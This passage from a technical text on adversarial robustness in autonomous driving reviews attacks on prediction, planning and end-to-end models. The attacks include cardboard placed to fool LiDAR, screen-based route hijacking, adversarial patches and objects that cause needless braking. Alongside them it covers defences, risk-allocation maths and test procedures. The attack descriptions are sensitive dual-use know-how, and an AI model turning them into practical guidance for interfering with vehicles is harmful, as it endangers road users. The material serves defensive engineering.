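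Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack to conceal an imminent collision. The attacker approaches normally, then steers into the victim. The victim's network predicted the attacker's path at the last moment when the victim could still have stopped before the junction. More than 70% of the attacker's paths led to a collision, but only about 2% of the predicted paths did. In the versions with realistic acceleration and steering, the attacker's approach differed from an ordinary one by only 2 or 3 cm on average. The network had almost no evidence of what the attacker would do next, so better training on past positions is unlikely to prevent this attack.

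### A parked car that seems to pull out

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to drive. The researchers placed small objects around a parked car, which caused a LiDAR detector to misestimate the car's position and heading. This in turn led the prediction network to predict that the car would pull out. The attack causes a detection error, but the detector still detects a vehicle in roughly the right place.

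In 100 recorded scenes, the parked car's predicted path crossed the victim's planned path in up to 63% of cases. The paper calls this the collision rate, but the parked car never moves, so the danger comes from the victim's reaction. With fewer attempts to find good positions for the objects, the attack still caused sudden braking, acceleration or a lane change in more than half of 400 planned paths.

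The researchers then put two pieces of A3-sized cardboard beside a real Tesla and drove a test car past at 5 or 10 km/h. In 18 of 20 runs, the planned path changed by more than 1 m on average. Cardboard in random positions had this effect in none of ten runs, and moving the pieces 30 cm from their chosen positions reduced the success rate to one run in five. Nobody tested the attack at 50 km/h, where the LiDAR would make far fewer scans of the parked car.

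One cheap defence checks the detected heading, which often jumped and sometimes reversed between frames. A car with wheelbase $W$, speed $v$ and maximum steering angle $\theta$ can turn in a time $\Delta t$ by at most

$$\Delta h = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta}{W}$$

With a 2.5 m wheelbase and a generous steering limit of 1 radian, a car moving at 1 m/s can turn at most 3.6° in a tenth of a second. The check flagged 44.5% of attacked scenes. Replacing the impossible readings with calculated ones reduced the rate of crossing paths from 40% to 25%. Running the detector five times with random variations reduced the rate to 18%, but took much more computation. The researchers did not report any attacks redesigned to get past these defences.

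### Hardening the prediction network

Deceptive paths tend to alternate between speeding up and slowing down, so Zhang and colleagues smoothed the paths and added random disturbances to the training data. Together, these measures reduced the error under attack by 26% but increased the error in ordinary traffic by 11%. In the lane-change example, the victim's planned braking fell from 12 to 6 m/s², still more than twice the limit. A separate check for unsteady acceleration detected 88% of attacks but flagged 27% of ordinary paths, because some ordinary drivers also speed up and slow down unevenly.

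Plain adversarial training causes a larger loss of accuracy in ordinary traffic. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* that it reduced one network's error under attack from 5.09 m to 3.81 m, but raised its ordinary error from 1.86 m to 2.52 m. They give two reasons. The network uses random sampling to predict several possible futures, which makes it hard to find strong attacks to train on. The attacks also keep changing during training, so the network may learn to ignore some information in past motion.

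Their own method removes the randomness when computing attacks, keeps training on ordinary drives, and adds artificial paths that a real car could follow. It reduced the error under attack by 46%, to 2.73 m, while the error without an attack rose by only 3%, to 1.91 m. When they connected the network to a planner, collisions under attack fell from ten to zero.

The hardened network's error under attack is still almost 50% larger than the original network's error in ordinary traffic. The figures use the best of five predictions, so a planner that relies on the most likely one may face larger errors. The attacks could move each recorded position by up to half a metre and didn't have to produce a drivable path, so the 46% doesn't measure protection against a real car. The method would do little against an attacker who approaches normally and then swerves.

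### A separate share for prediction

If the planner brakes only for pedestrians whose predicted path crosses the car's, the prediction network can veto braking. A wrong prediction about a detected pedestrian contributed to the Uber crash in Tempe. As with a plausibility check that can veto braking, prediction must wrongly clear fewer than one detected pedestrian in 1,000 under every attack in the attack set, even if perception is perfect. If perception uses half of that limit, prediction's limit falls to one in 2,000. Engineers need to count the encounters in which a wrong prediction makes the car brake too late, because they can't derive this rate from an average error in metres. A 3 m error may be harmless if the predicted path still crosses the car's, while a 50 cm error may make the planner ignore somebody.

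The published experiments all manipulated vehicles, not pedestrians. AdvDO also changed predictions for other road users, though much less than for the attacker's own car. A maker should therefore test whether a car driving near a crossing can change the path the maker's network predicts for a pedestrian.

### Planning for every reachable position

A planner can avoid depending on the network by considering every position a road user could reach, given assumed limits on speed and acceleration. Suppose a pedestrian is $w$ metres from the car's path and can move at up to $u$ metres per second. They need at least $w/u$ seconds to reach the path. The car is safe if it can pass them within that time or stop before it reaches them. Ignoring the car's length, the hardest case is a pedestrian just too far ahead for it to pass in time, at a distance of $vw/u$. With a braking delay $t$ and deceleration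 $a$, the car can stop within that distance if

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le \frac{v\,w}{u} \qquad\text{or}\qquad v \le 2a\left(\frac{w}{u} - t\right)$$

The example car has a 0.5 s delay and brakes at 7 m/s². If a pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s is 3 m from its path, the car may drive at 50 km/h. If the pedestrian is 1.5 m away, the car must slow to 13 km/h. It must also slow to 13 km/h if the pedestrian is 3 m away but might run at 4 m/s.

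This rule uses the pedestrian's current position, so misleading past motion can't relax it. It still depends on perception to find the pedestrian and measure their position, and its guarantee holds only if the pedestrian moves no faster than the assumed maximum speed. It also makes the car slow down for people just standing near the kerb.

Traffic in neighbouring lanes is harder to handle. A car 1 m to the side that accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² closes the gap in one second, so a strict worst-case planner could hardly ever drive beside another vehicle. The maker therefore has to assume that other drivers won't deliberately swerve into its car, but the attacker in Schumann and colleagues' collision test does that. If the planner relies on this assumption, the attack set has to explicitly exclude deliberate ramming.

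A maker could also combine the two approaches. The planner would brake hard only if the reachable positions, under the stated assumptions, required it. A prediction alone could trigger only braking below 0.25 g. The falsely predicted lane change would then slow the car but not cause an emergency stop. But if the neighbouring car really did cut in, hard braking would start later than it would with a planner that braked hard on the prediction alone.

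### End-to-end driving

An *end-to-end* driving model uses one network to turn camera images and navigation instructions into a path for the car, and a simple controller then steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. The planner doesn't receive a separate list of objects that an assessor could check for missing pedestrians, or a separate prediction that the assessor could test. The maker therefore can't divide the robustness requirement between detection and prediction. Some models can also describe their reasoning in words, but the description isn't an independent check, because the same network produces it from the same images.

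Earlier attacks on camera-based driving mostly aimed to cause an immediate crash or traffic violation. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an attack meant to lead a car to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker's car drives about 12 m ahead of the victim with a screen on its rear, and changes the pattern on the screen according to how the victim responds. In a simulator, this *route hijacking* succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two end-to-end models. Across both models, it worked in 25 of 26 trials with one junction and 20 of 26 with three.

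The hijacked cars appeared to drive normally. One of the models braked hard less often on average under attack than when it drove the same routes without the attack, and its steering was about as steady. The attacker turned off the screen at red lights and stop signs so that the victim would obey them. In tests of one false route, the attack kept the victim on it to the end in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. The three failures came in heavy rain or when low sun changed the screen's colours. Sun and colleagues' physical tests used small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen, so they are weak evidence about full-sized cars in traffic.

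Route hijacking violates neither of the example car's two goals, since it can succeed without making the car overlook a pedestrian or brake for nothing. A monitor that checks only for collisions, harsh braking or traffic violations would probably not detect it. The maker needs a third goal, such as never leaving the planned route without alerting the passenger or a remote operator. A separate monitor could compare the route with the car's position from satellite signals and motion sensors, which the screen doesn't affect. It would have to respond to the first wrong turn, because a third of the test routes had only one junction. Since roadworks can also force a detour, it makes more sense to respond first with an alert than with an emergency stop. If the attacker also forges satellite signals, the monitor may fail too, so the maker has to test that combined attack or explicitly exclude it.

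The pedestrian goal needs a different monitor, such as a separate braking system that uses the LiDAR, the radar and the rule about reachable positions to stop the car whatever path the network has chosen. The end-to-end network's share then depends on how often this system fails under attack, as the camera network's share did. The maker still has to test whether the attack also affects the LiDAR or radar. A monitor that reuses the driving network's internal image features gets no separate credit.

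The braking system also doesn't protect against false braking, because it can't cancel the end-to-end network's braking for the life-sized poster. Preventing that hard stop would require vetoing or limiting the network's braking, which would pose the same risk to real pedestrians as any other veto.

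## Choosing how cautiously the planner brakes

The planner seldom has conclusive evidence that a pedestrian is ahead. It may have only a camera detection with middling confidence, or an unlabeled cluster of laser points, and it must decide whether that is enough to brake. A planner that brakes on weak evidence will brake for more real pedestrians, including some that an attacker has partly hidden, but an attacker can also stop the vehicle more easily with a fake one.

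### The braking threshold

Let $p$ be the planner's estimate of the probability that a pedestrian is in the car's path, $M$ the cost of not braking for a real pedestrian, and $F$ the cost of stopping for nobody. Driving on costs $pM$ on average and braking costs $(1-p)F$, so braking pays when

$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The example car's limit for false braking is a thousand times looser than its limit for missed-detection collisions, which amounts to setting $M = 1000F$. The threshold is then 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The car should stop at exactly that probability, even though 1,000 of every 1,001 such stops would be needless.

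An attacker can therefore make the vehicle brake even if the planner's estimated probability of a pedestrian stays low. Suppose the odds that somebody is about to step out from behind a particular parked van are 1 to 20,000. A detector that responds to 40% of half-hidden pedestrians and 2% of vans with nobody behind them is 20 times as likely to respond when a pedestrian is there, so a response raises the odds to 1 to 1,000, the threshold for braking. A life-sized poster that the camera labels as a person provides much stronger evidence.

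If the planner discounts evidence that somebody might have faked, it also discounts the same evidence from real pedestrians. The planner can't use a detector's confidence directly as $p$, because a confidence of 0.05 may mean a 5% chance of a pedestrian or almost no chance, and engineers have to measure which.

### A car close behind

A hard stop is more dangerous when another car is following closely. Suppose a car is 10 m behind at the same 50 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and can also brake at 7 m/s². If the example car brakes at 7 m/s², the follower hits it with a speed difference of about 38 km/h. If the example car slows at only 2 m/s², the follower never gets closer than about 7 m. The example car can brake at up to just under 4 m/s² without being hit.

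If one hard stop in 20 with a car this close ended in a crash as bad as hitting a pedestrian, the threshold would rise from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 21. (The follower may also hit the car when the pedestrian is real. Counting that moves the threshold only to 1 in 20.)

But a planner that adjusts its threshold this way is open to a new hiding attack. Somebody who tailgates the car makes it about 50 times less sensitive to pedestrians, without touching a sensor. A maker that wants the adjustment should cap it and include a tailgating driver in the attack set.

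### Speed and graded braking

Speed changes both how much harm an error does and how much time the car has to decide. If hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h did a fifth of the harm of hitting one at 50 km/h, and a false stop did the same harm at both speeds, the threshold at 30 km/h would be 1 in 201. The slower car can also wait for better evidence. With a pedestrian in view from 40 m, it has 3.7 seconds before it must brake, compared with 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, 0.7 at 60 km/h and 0.2 at 70 km/h.

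The planner also has more choices than driving on or stopping. It can release the accelerator, brake mildly, and brake fully only if the evidence grows. Moving from a gentler response to a stronger one pays when

$$p > \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta F + \Delta M}$$

where $\Delta F$ is the extra cost if nobody is there and $\Delta M$ is the harm the stronger response avoids if somebody is. The table uses invented costs, with a false hard stop as the unit. The impact speeds assume that the car chooses one response at 40 m and never changes it.

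| Response | Impact speed | Cost if a pedestrian is there | Cost if nobody is there | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 50 km/h | 1,000 | 0 | – |
| Release the accelerator (0.5 m/s²) | 46 km/h | 800 | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Brake mildly (2 m/s²) | 28 km/h | 300 | 0.1 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Brake fully (7 m/s²) | Stops in time | 0 | 1 | 1 in 330 |

The planner now brakes fully only at three times the previous level of suspicion, because mild braking has already removed most of the expected harm. But it starts to slow the car on much weaker evidence than before.

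Mild braking also gives the planner more time to decide. If the car starts slowing at 2 m/s² when the pedestrian is 40 m away, it can wait 2.3 seconds instead of 1.4 before deciding whether to brake fully, and the camera captures about 70 frames instead of 42. If nobody is there, the car has slowed to 37 km/h, and its deceleration has stayed below the 0.25 g threshold for false braking.

With graded braking, the vehicle therefore only slows down in response to many weak attacks that make it detect nonexistent objects. Graded braking does little against the poster, which looks more like a person as the camera gets closer.

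### Harmless objects that stop a planner

An attacker may not need to fake anything to make a vehicle brake needlessly. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles, that make a planner stop or give up a manoeuvre although the road is clear. Their tool, PlanFuzz, is a *fuzzer*, a program that keeps altering another program's inputs until that program behaves incorrectly.

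1. Engineers write down *planning invariants*. Each one names a driving situation, the conditions under which nearby objects shouldn't matter, and what the car should then do. For example, if every stationary object is outside the lane, the car should keep driving.
2. PlanFuzz adds random objects to a recorded situation. If an object breaks the conditions, the tool moves it to the nearest position that satisfies them.
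3. It runs the planner and measures how close the code came to a decision to stop. If the code stops when the free width is less than the car's width, the measure includes the difference between those two numbers. The tool keeps the arrangements that came closest, varies them and tries again.

Wan and colleagues tested planners from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI, in tests covering eight driving situations, including intersections, lane changes and parking. They found nine weaknesses, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. All seven Apollo weaknesses also existed in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

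| Situation | Weaknesses | What the planner did | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 3 | Stopped for good or braked hard | Overly wide safety margins around objects and vehicles beside the lane |
| Crossing an intersection | 3 | Stopped for good or braked hard | It treated people standing nearby or walking away as a conflict, and parked bicycles as waiting traffic |
| Changing lane, or passing an obstacle in the oncoming lane | 3 | Gave up the manoeuvre, in two cases stopping for good | It treated vehicles outside the target lane as blocking it (2), or had a probable programming error (1) |

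PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a weakness when it started from recorded situations known to lead to one. Random sampling within the same conditions took 208 seconds, and a conventional fuzzer found none in 24 hours.

The clearest example is Apollo's margin of 0.4 m around stationary objects. When objects sit just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 m wide, subtracting the two margins leaves 1.9 m. The software is set for a car 2.11 m wide, so it treats the empty lane as blocked. Autoware's margin was 1.2 m. In a simulation, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 m short of two boxes beside the road and was still there half an hour later.

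Wan and colleagues also drove a real car manually past a box and a rubbish bin beside a lane they had marked in a car park, then ran Autoware on the recorded LiDAR data. Autoware decided to stop in every frame. The test shows that the weakness also occurs with real sensor data, although Autoware was not controlling the car.

PlanFuzz gave the planners the true position and size of every object, so none of the nine weaknesses involves a perception error. A better network, another sensor or a longer memory would not help, because a planner can behave badly even when its information is correct.

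Only one of the nine weaknesses, probably a programming error, is easy to fix. The other eight come from deliberate caution, and reducing it might cause collisions. In the narrow lane, a margin of 29 cm would let the car through, but engineers may have chosen 40 cm for a good reason. Wan and colleagues suggest shrinking the margin as the car slows, since a slower car needs less room.

### Later work on newer planners

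The planners in that study are old, and there is less evidence on newer ones. *FuzzSense* (2025) describes a simulation of *Autoware.Universe*, the successor to the version Wan and colleagues tested. False LiDAR points outside the lane, about 30 m away, caused no unsafe change in the car's behaviour, which is an improvement on the older version. Points in the car's path made it brake, and points close in front brought it to a complete stop. The trial was small and included no search for the worst arrangement of points, so it doesn't show that the planner is no longer vulnerable to objects beside the lane.

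Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Adversaries*, searched for layouts of bins, benches, trees and hydrants that follow street-design rules but mislead Apollo's perception. Unlike PlanFuzz, their tool didn't need access to the source code. In a simulator, the layouts made Apollo break 15 of 24 traffic laws, mostly by hesitating or failing to proceed. Such layouts can also cause dangerous driving. In one case, a group of bins overloaded the perception system and Apollo mistook a red light for green.

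Learned planners get stuck too. *SimADFuzz* (2024), whose tests include a learned planner called InterFuser, reports 35 distinct violations, including 11 in which the car got stuck and four collisions. In one case, the car failed to change lanes when a pedestrian ahead stood still for too long. InterFuser was limited to a cautious 5 m/s, which may explain why no test found it speeding.

A learned planner has no margin that an engineer can inspect and correct, and an attacker can target braking directly. *Off the Rails* (2026) formulates an attack on planners that generate a path from camera images, with sudden braking as one of the attacker's stated objectives. The attack assumes full knowledge of the network and the ability to alter its camera input, which is more access than an attacker needs to place a box beside the road.

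### False braking in production cars

The record of ordinary cars shows what false braking does when nobody is attacking. NHTSA has investigated several models with driver assistance.

| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Alleged crashes | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Engineering analysis from April 2024 |
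| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis from January 2025 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall in May 2026 |

Tesla owners typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Many feared a rear-end crash, according to WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation*. But NHTSA (2026) identified no collisions and closed the case, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lane. Complaints had fallen to three in 2026, after software updates in early 2022. The agency said that closing the case did not rule out a defect, and that some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

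Honda's record is worse. NHTSA (2022) opened the CR-V and Accord investigation with 278 complaints and six alleged crashes. By April 2024, NHTSA had identified 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related, and had moved to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reports 2,876 consumer complaints, but the agency's document lists 1,294, so the larger number probably includes reports from Honda. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a CarComplaints page, lists the Insight and Passport case as pending, with no recall.

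Hyundai's recall is the clearest case in which the defect was too much caution. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the camera software was "conservatively tuned" and could brake earlier than drivers expected. In four of the 376 reports, a closely following vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. The remedy is new software that changes when braking starts and at what distance from the vehicle ahead.

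These figures bear on the assumption that one false stop in a thousand ends in a crash as bad as hitting a pedestrian. One in 61 of the CR-V and Accord reports involves an alleged crash, as does one in 94 of Hyundai's. For Tesla, zero in 25,900 is consistent with a true rate of up to one in about 8,600. None of these is a crash rate per false stop. People are much more likely to report a crash than a false stop that only scared them, and NHTSA found that Tesla complaints rose with publicity. Most rear-end crashes are also less serious than hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h. One in a thousand is a defensible guess, but a carmaker needs data from its own cars.

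A different problem is that driverless taxis can stop and stay stopped. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which traffic cones held up a Waymo taxi for more than ten minutes, although they weren't blocking its way. Other drivers had to use the oncoming lane. The car called remote operators twice, which made things worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner, though Waymo had published no explanation. *STCLocker* (2025), which searches for situations where automated cars wait for one another indefinitely, cites news reports of six Waymo taxis blocking a San Francisco freeway ramp and of others obstructing traffic near a music festival.

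### Whether a needless stop is safe

Many engineers treat a needless stop as the safe failure, because a stationary car can't run anybody over and the delay is usually a few seconds. The Tesla decision supports this view, as do the practitioners in *From Research to Practice* (2026). They considered deadlocks between automated vehicles less critical than collisions and not a current priority, although they expected deadlocks to matter more with larger fleets.

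Wan and colleagues object that an attacker chooses where the car stops. A hard stop on a motorway exit ramp may cause a rear-end crash, and a car stuck outside a fire station may delay an emergency crew. They name unfair competition between taxi companies as a possible motive, along with political and financial ones.

The Tesla record provides little evidence about such an attacker. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s². The tailgating driver in the earlier example could cope with that, but not with a full stop at 7 m/s². The Tesla drivers could also override the braking by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless car has nobody to do that. The evidence supports treating brief, moderate slowing as nearly harmless, but it doesn't cover hard stops in close traffic or a car that blocks a road for half an hour.

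Needless stops can also lead a maker to weaken the braking, as Uber did before the fatal crash in Tempe. Hyundai's new software may be sound, and the recall report doesn't suggest that it protects anyone less. But an attacker who could stop a whole fleet at will would put its maker under much stronger pressure than Hyundai faced from 376 reports.

A permanent stop is the easier problem to solve, because a stationary car can keep collecting evidence and then creep forward. At 5 km/h, with the same half-second delay, it stops within 0.9 m. A planner that is allowed to creep after a timeout, with smaller margins at low speed, would avoid stopping permanently in several of the cases PlanFuzz found. It should still wait if a sensor continues to report something in the car's path.

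### How much risk caution can carry

Braking more cautiously can offset some of the risk from missed detections, but it also causes false hard stops, which the example fleet must limit to 400 a year. If the cautious rule causes $k$ false hard stops for each pedestrian it saves, it can save at most $400/k$ pedestrians a year within that limit.

| False hard stops per pedestrian saved | Pedestrians saved per year, at most | Share of the fleet's 400,000 encounters |
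|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 40 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the other safeguards miss one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary driving, caution can make up nearly all of the shortfall only if at least one in 11 of the extra hard stops is for a real person. The proportion may be far lower if the planner brakes hard at a 1 in 1,001 chance that someone is there. If false detections already use half of the 400 stops, every figure in the last two columns halves.

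The limit is stricter under attack. The car may brake hard in at most one in 1,000 encounters with each appearing attack in the attack set. The car fails this requirement if any attack in the set can reliably produce enough evidence of an obstacle to cross the planner's threshold for hard braking. A maker that includes posters in its attack set therefore can't rely on hard braking in response to weak camera evidence to cover any of the risk of missed detections, unless another safeguard rules out the false obstacle before the brakes engage.

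The planner can shift some of the risk to mild braking, below 0.25 g, which the false-braking goal doesn't count. The goal should then have a separate limit for mild braking, because an attacker who slows every passing car by 13 km/h can still disrupt a road. The credit for mild braking is the share of pedestrians that the other safeguards detect in the 0.9 seconds it adds. This share may be large for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, or for an adversarial patch that stops working at close range. It is zero for an adversarial coat that works at every distance, because if the LiDAR's unlabelled points prompt only mild braking, the car still hits the pedestrian, at 28 km/h instead of 50.

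## Testing the whole allocation

A maker can give every safeguard a sensible share and the car can still fail, because the shares have to work under every attack and for both goals at once. The allocation below uses invented figures to show how to check this for the example car. Its limit is looser than the earlier one, to make the differences easy to see. Under any attack in the attack set, the car may miss the pedestrian in at most 5% of encounters. Under the earlier risk budget, this is tolerable only if the example fleet meets no more than about eight such attacks a year.

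Only the camera, LiDAR and radar get credit. The tracker gets none because the attack set includes objects that work from the moment the pedestrian comes into view. The map gets no credit because it doesn't show pedestrians, and connected cars get no credit because an attacker can wait until none is nearby.

### Miss rates and the braking rule

The engineers have measured how often each sensor channel misses the pedestrian throughout the detection window.

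| Hiding attack | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Radar misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera attack | 80% | 2% | 10% |
| LiDAR attack | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Joint attack | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Assume for now that the misses are conditionally independent given the attack. If any one sensor can trigger braking, the car fails only when all three miss, so the three rates multiply. If two sensors must agree, the car fails when at least two miss:

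$$P = p_C\,p_L + p_C\,p_R + p_L\,p_R - 2\,p_C\,p_L\,p_R$$

Each of the three products includes the case in which all three sensors miss, so the last term corrects the sum to count that case only once.

| Hiding attack | Car fails if any sensor can trigger braking | Car fails if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Camera attack | 0.16% | 9.5% |
| LiDAR attack | 0.18% | 10.6% |
| Joint attack | 9% | 45% |

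Only the joint attack breaks the 5% limit when any sensor can trigger braking, but all three attacks break it when two sensors must agree. The 10% of pedestrians that the radar misses hardly matter under the any-sensor rule, but they account for most of the failures under the two-sensor rule when an attacker has disabled the camera or the LiDAR.

To bring the joint attack within the limit under the any-sensor rule, the maker could improve the camera network. The LiDAR and radar both miss the pedestrian in 15% of encounters, and the network's miss rate in those encounters would have to fall from 60% to at most a third. Reducing the radar's miss rate from 30% to below 17% would also work, as would reducing the LiDAR's from 50% to below 28%. But an attacker can redesign the object for the improved car, so the engineers then have to measure all three rates again.

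### What the two-sensor rule buys

Requiring two sensors is meant to reduce false braking. Suppose the maker also sets a 5% limit on false braking under any appearing attack, and its engineers measure how often each sensor reports a person who isn't there.

| Appearing attack | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | Car brakes if any sensor can trigger it | Car brakes if two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
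| Pedestrian projected onto the road | 70% | 1% | 5% | 72% | 4.2% |
| False LiDAR points | 1% | 60% | 5% | 62% | 3.6% |
| Joint attack | 50% | 40% | 20% | 76% | 30% |

Requiring two sensors reduces false braking for the projected pedestrian from 72% to 4.2%. It also makes the car about 60 times as likely to miss a real pedestrian under the camera attack. Against attacks on a single sensor, each rule meets one goal but not the other. Neither rule meets either goal against the joint attacks.

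The car could instead brake hard when two sensors report a person and mildly, below 0.25 g, when only one does. Under the camera attack, exactly one sensor reports the pedestrian in 9.3% of encounters. The car would stay within the limit only if a second sensor detected the person in about half of these encounters during the 0.9 seconds that mild braking adds. Under the LiDAR attack, the second sensor would have to do so slightly more often. Under the joint attack, all three sensors miss the pedestrian in 9% of encounters, so extra time for a second sensor can't bring failures below 5%.

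### Without the independence assumption

If the engineers can't assume independence, they have to use the upper bounds given earlier. These are the lowest miss rate under the any-sensor rule and the sum of the two lowest if two sensors must agree. Under the two-sensor rule, every failure also involves at least two misses, so the failure rate can't exceed half the sum of all three miss rates. The table uses the lower of the two bounds for that rule.

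| Hiding attack | Any sensor: independent | Any sensor: no assumption | Two agree: independent | Two agree: no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera attack | 0.16% | 2% | 9.5% | 12% |
| LiDAR attack | 0.18% | 2% | 10.6% | 12% |
| Joint attack | 9% | 30% | 45% | 70% |

The any-sensor rule still meets the limit for both single-sensor attacks. For these attacks, the maker only has to prove that the LiDAR misses at most 2% of pedestrians under the camera attack and that the camera misses at most 2% under the LiDAR attack, without having to prove independence.

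The false-braking claim is more fragile. When braking requires two sensors to agree, and their errors are not assumed to be independent, the upper bound on false braking is 6% for both the projected pedestrian and the false LiDAR points, which is above the 5% limit. At least one of the LiDAR and the radar wrongly reports a person in about 6.0% of encounters with the projection. A rise to 7.1% in the encounters where the camera is fooled would be enough to push the car's false-braking rate over the limit.

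Dependence between the sensors' misses can have a large effect in the joint hiding attack. Suppose the attack's object, like the patterned board in the earlier example, faces the car in half of all encounters. Suppose also that the camera, LiDAR and radar miss 90%, 80% and 50% of pedestrians in those encounters, and 30%, 20% and 10% in the others. The averages match the 60%, 50% and 30% in the table, but all three sensors miss the pedestrian in 18% of encounters, twice the 9% calculated earlier. If the attacker always turns the object towards the car, all three miss the pedestrian in 36% of encounters. This exceeds the 30% bound because the bound came from averages over both orientations.

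### The joint test procedure

The engineers can check the calculation in four steps.

1. **Attack each safeguard alone.** They design the strongest attack they can for each one and record what every other safeguard reports in the same runs. This fills in the miss rates and also shows which misses coincide.
2. **Attack the full chain with full knowledge.** The attack now aims at the car's behaviour, a collision or a hard stop, and its designers know the sensors, fusion, tracker and planner.
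3. **Disable the safeguards one at a time.** They repeat the attacks with one safeguard switched off and compare the failure rate with the allocation's prediction.
4. **Count collisions and false stops in closed loop.** They measure both for every configuration, with the same software and settings.

If the three sensors fail independently under the joint hiding attack, all of them will miss the pedestrian in about 90 of 1,000 runs. The engineers will see about 180 such runs if the object's orientation matters as described above. They should then replace the product of the individual miss rates with the measured rate, because they needed the product only to plan the allocation before testing all the sensors together.

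Testing a 5% limit on the failure rate takes far fewer runs than testing the limits for ordinary driving. If 59 runs of an attack produce no failures, the maker can be 95% confident that the car meets the limit. But a car with a true failure rate of 2%, which meets the limit, would still have at least one failure in 59 runs about 70% of the time. With 300 runs, the maker can allow up to eight failures at the same confidence, and that car would pass about 85% of the time.

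#### Choosing joint attacks

Nobody can test every combination of attacks. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues offer a way to choose which ones to test. They use a graph in which each node is an attack, an error in one part of the car or a physical result, and each arrow represents the condition under which one node leads to the next. Two experts draw the graph separately, then reconcile their versions.

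In their example, an attacker uses a LiDAR spoofer to fake a vehicle. The direct method of causing hard braking requires a false object very close to the car, which is difficult to create. It is more feasible to fake a moving vehicle at medium range that the prediction module expects to cross the car's path. An engineer who tested only the direct method might wrongly conclude that the attack was impractical.

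Fifteen researchers in vehicle security reviewed such graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each of six criteria. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs can therefore help testers decide which attacks to test, but they provide no failure rates.

#### Making the attack strong enough

An attack that fails in a test may have been a poor attack. In Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' simulations, the flower pattern failed on one pedestrian of normal size. It did stop the car when it replaced the face of a stop sign or when the researchers enlarged a pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a sign. Testers who gave up after the failure would have missed the version that succeeded with two walking pedestrians.

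*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial patches on a simulated road. A patch designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting had no effect on a driving program called TCP. A patch that allowed for the lighting stopped the car in all three trials, and similar patches stopped cars driven by two other programs, NEAT and Rails. All three programs use cameras without LiDAR or radar, so these results don't show how a car with several kinds of sensor would respond.

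#### Switching safeguards off

For the example car under the any-sensor rule, the allocation predicts these failure rates:

| Hiding attack | All sensors on | Camera off | LiDAR off | Radar off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera attack | 0.16% | 0.2% | 8% | 1.6% |
| LiDAR attack | 0.18% | 9% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Joint attack | 9% | 15% | 18% | 30% |

If switching off the LiDAR under the camera attack produces failures in 80% of runs rather than 8%, the radar's detections probably can't trigger the brakes until the LiDAR confirms them. The table also shows that the car can't meet the limit under a camera attack while its LiDAR is not working, so it needs a rule for that case, such as driving more slowly.

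When two safeguards back each other up, removing one at a time can fail to show that either matters. Wong and colleagues also designed patches to steer the car out of its lane. The patches changed the direction chosen by the networks in TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed on course. Both programs have a rule that uses satellite positioning to override the network if its planned path veers too far from the direction of the next point on the route. With this rule switched off, TCP left its lane. NEAT still steered correctly, probably because its steering controller smoothed out the patch's effect.

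When the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant wrong direction, NEAT stayed in its lane with the rule on and left it with the rule off. Testing only the patch could have made the rule look worthless, because the controller could absorb the patch's weak effect even with the rule off. Engineers should therefore also switch off safeguards in pairs and inject larger errors than their best attack produces.

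#### Closing the loop

*AD²* (2026) distinguishes closed-loop tests from open-loop tests, which run the driving system on recorded drives. Only a closed-loop test shows whether braking early changes the view enough for the camera to detect a pedestrian it first missed, or whether a false stop leads to a rear-end collision.

*MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that runs closed-loop adversarial tests with simulated software, the car's hardware, or a real vehicle connected to the simulation. It includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. A fixed collection like this is a useful start, but testing also needs attacks designed for the particular car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues that closed-loop tests should run on real hardware, and cites the stop-sign experiments by Wang and colleagues as a reason.

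### When component results mislead

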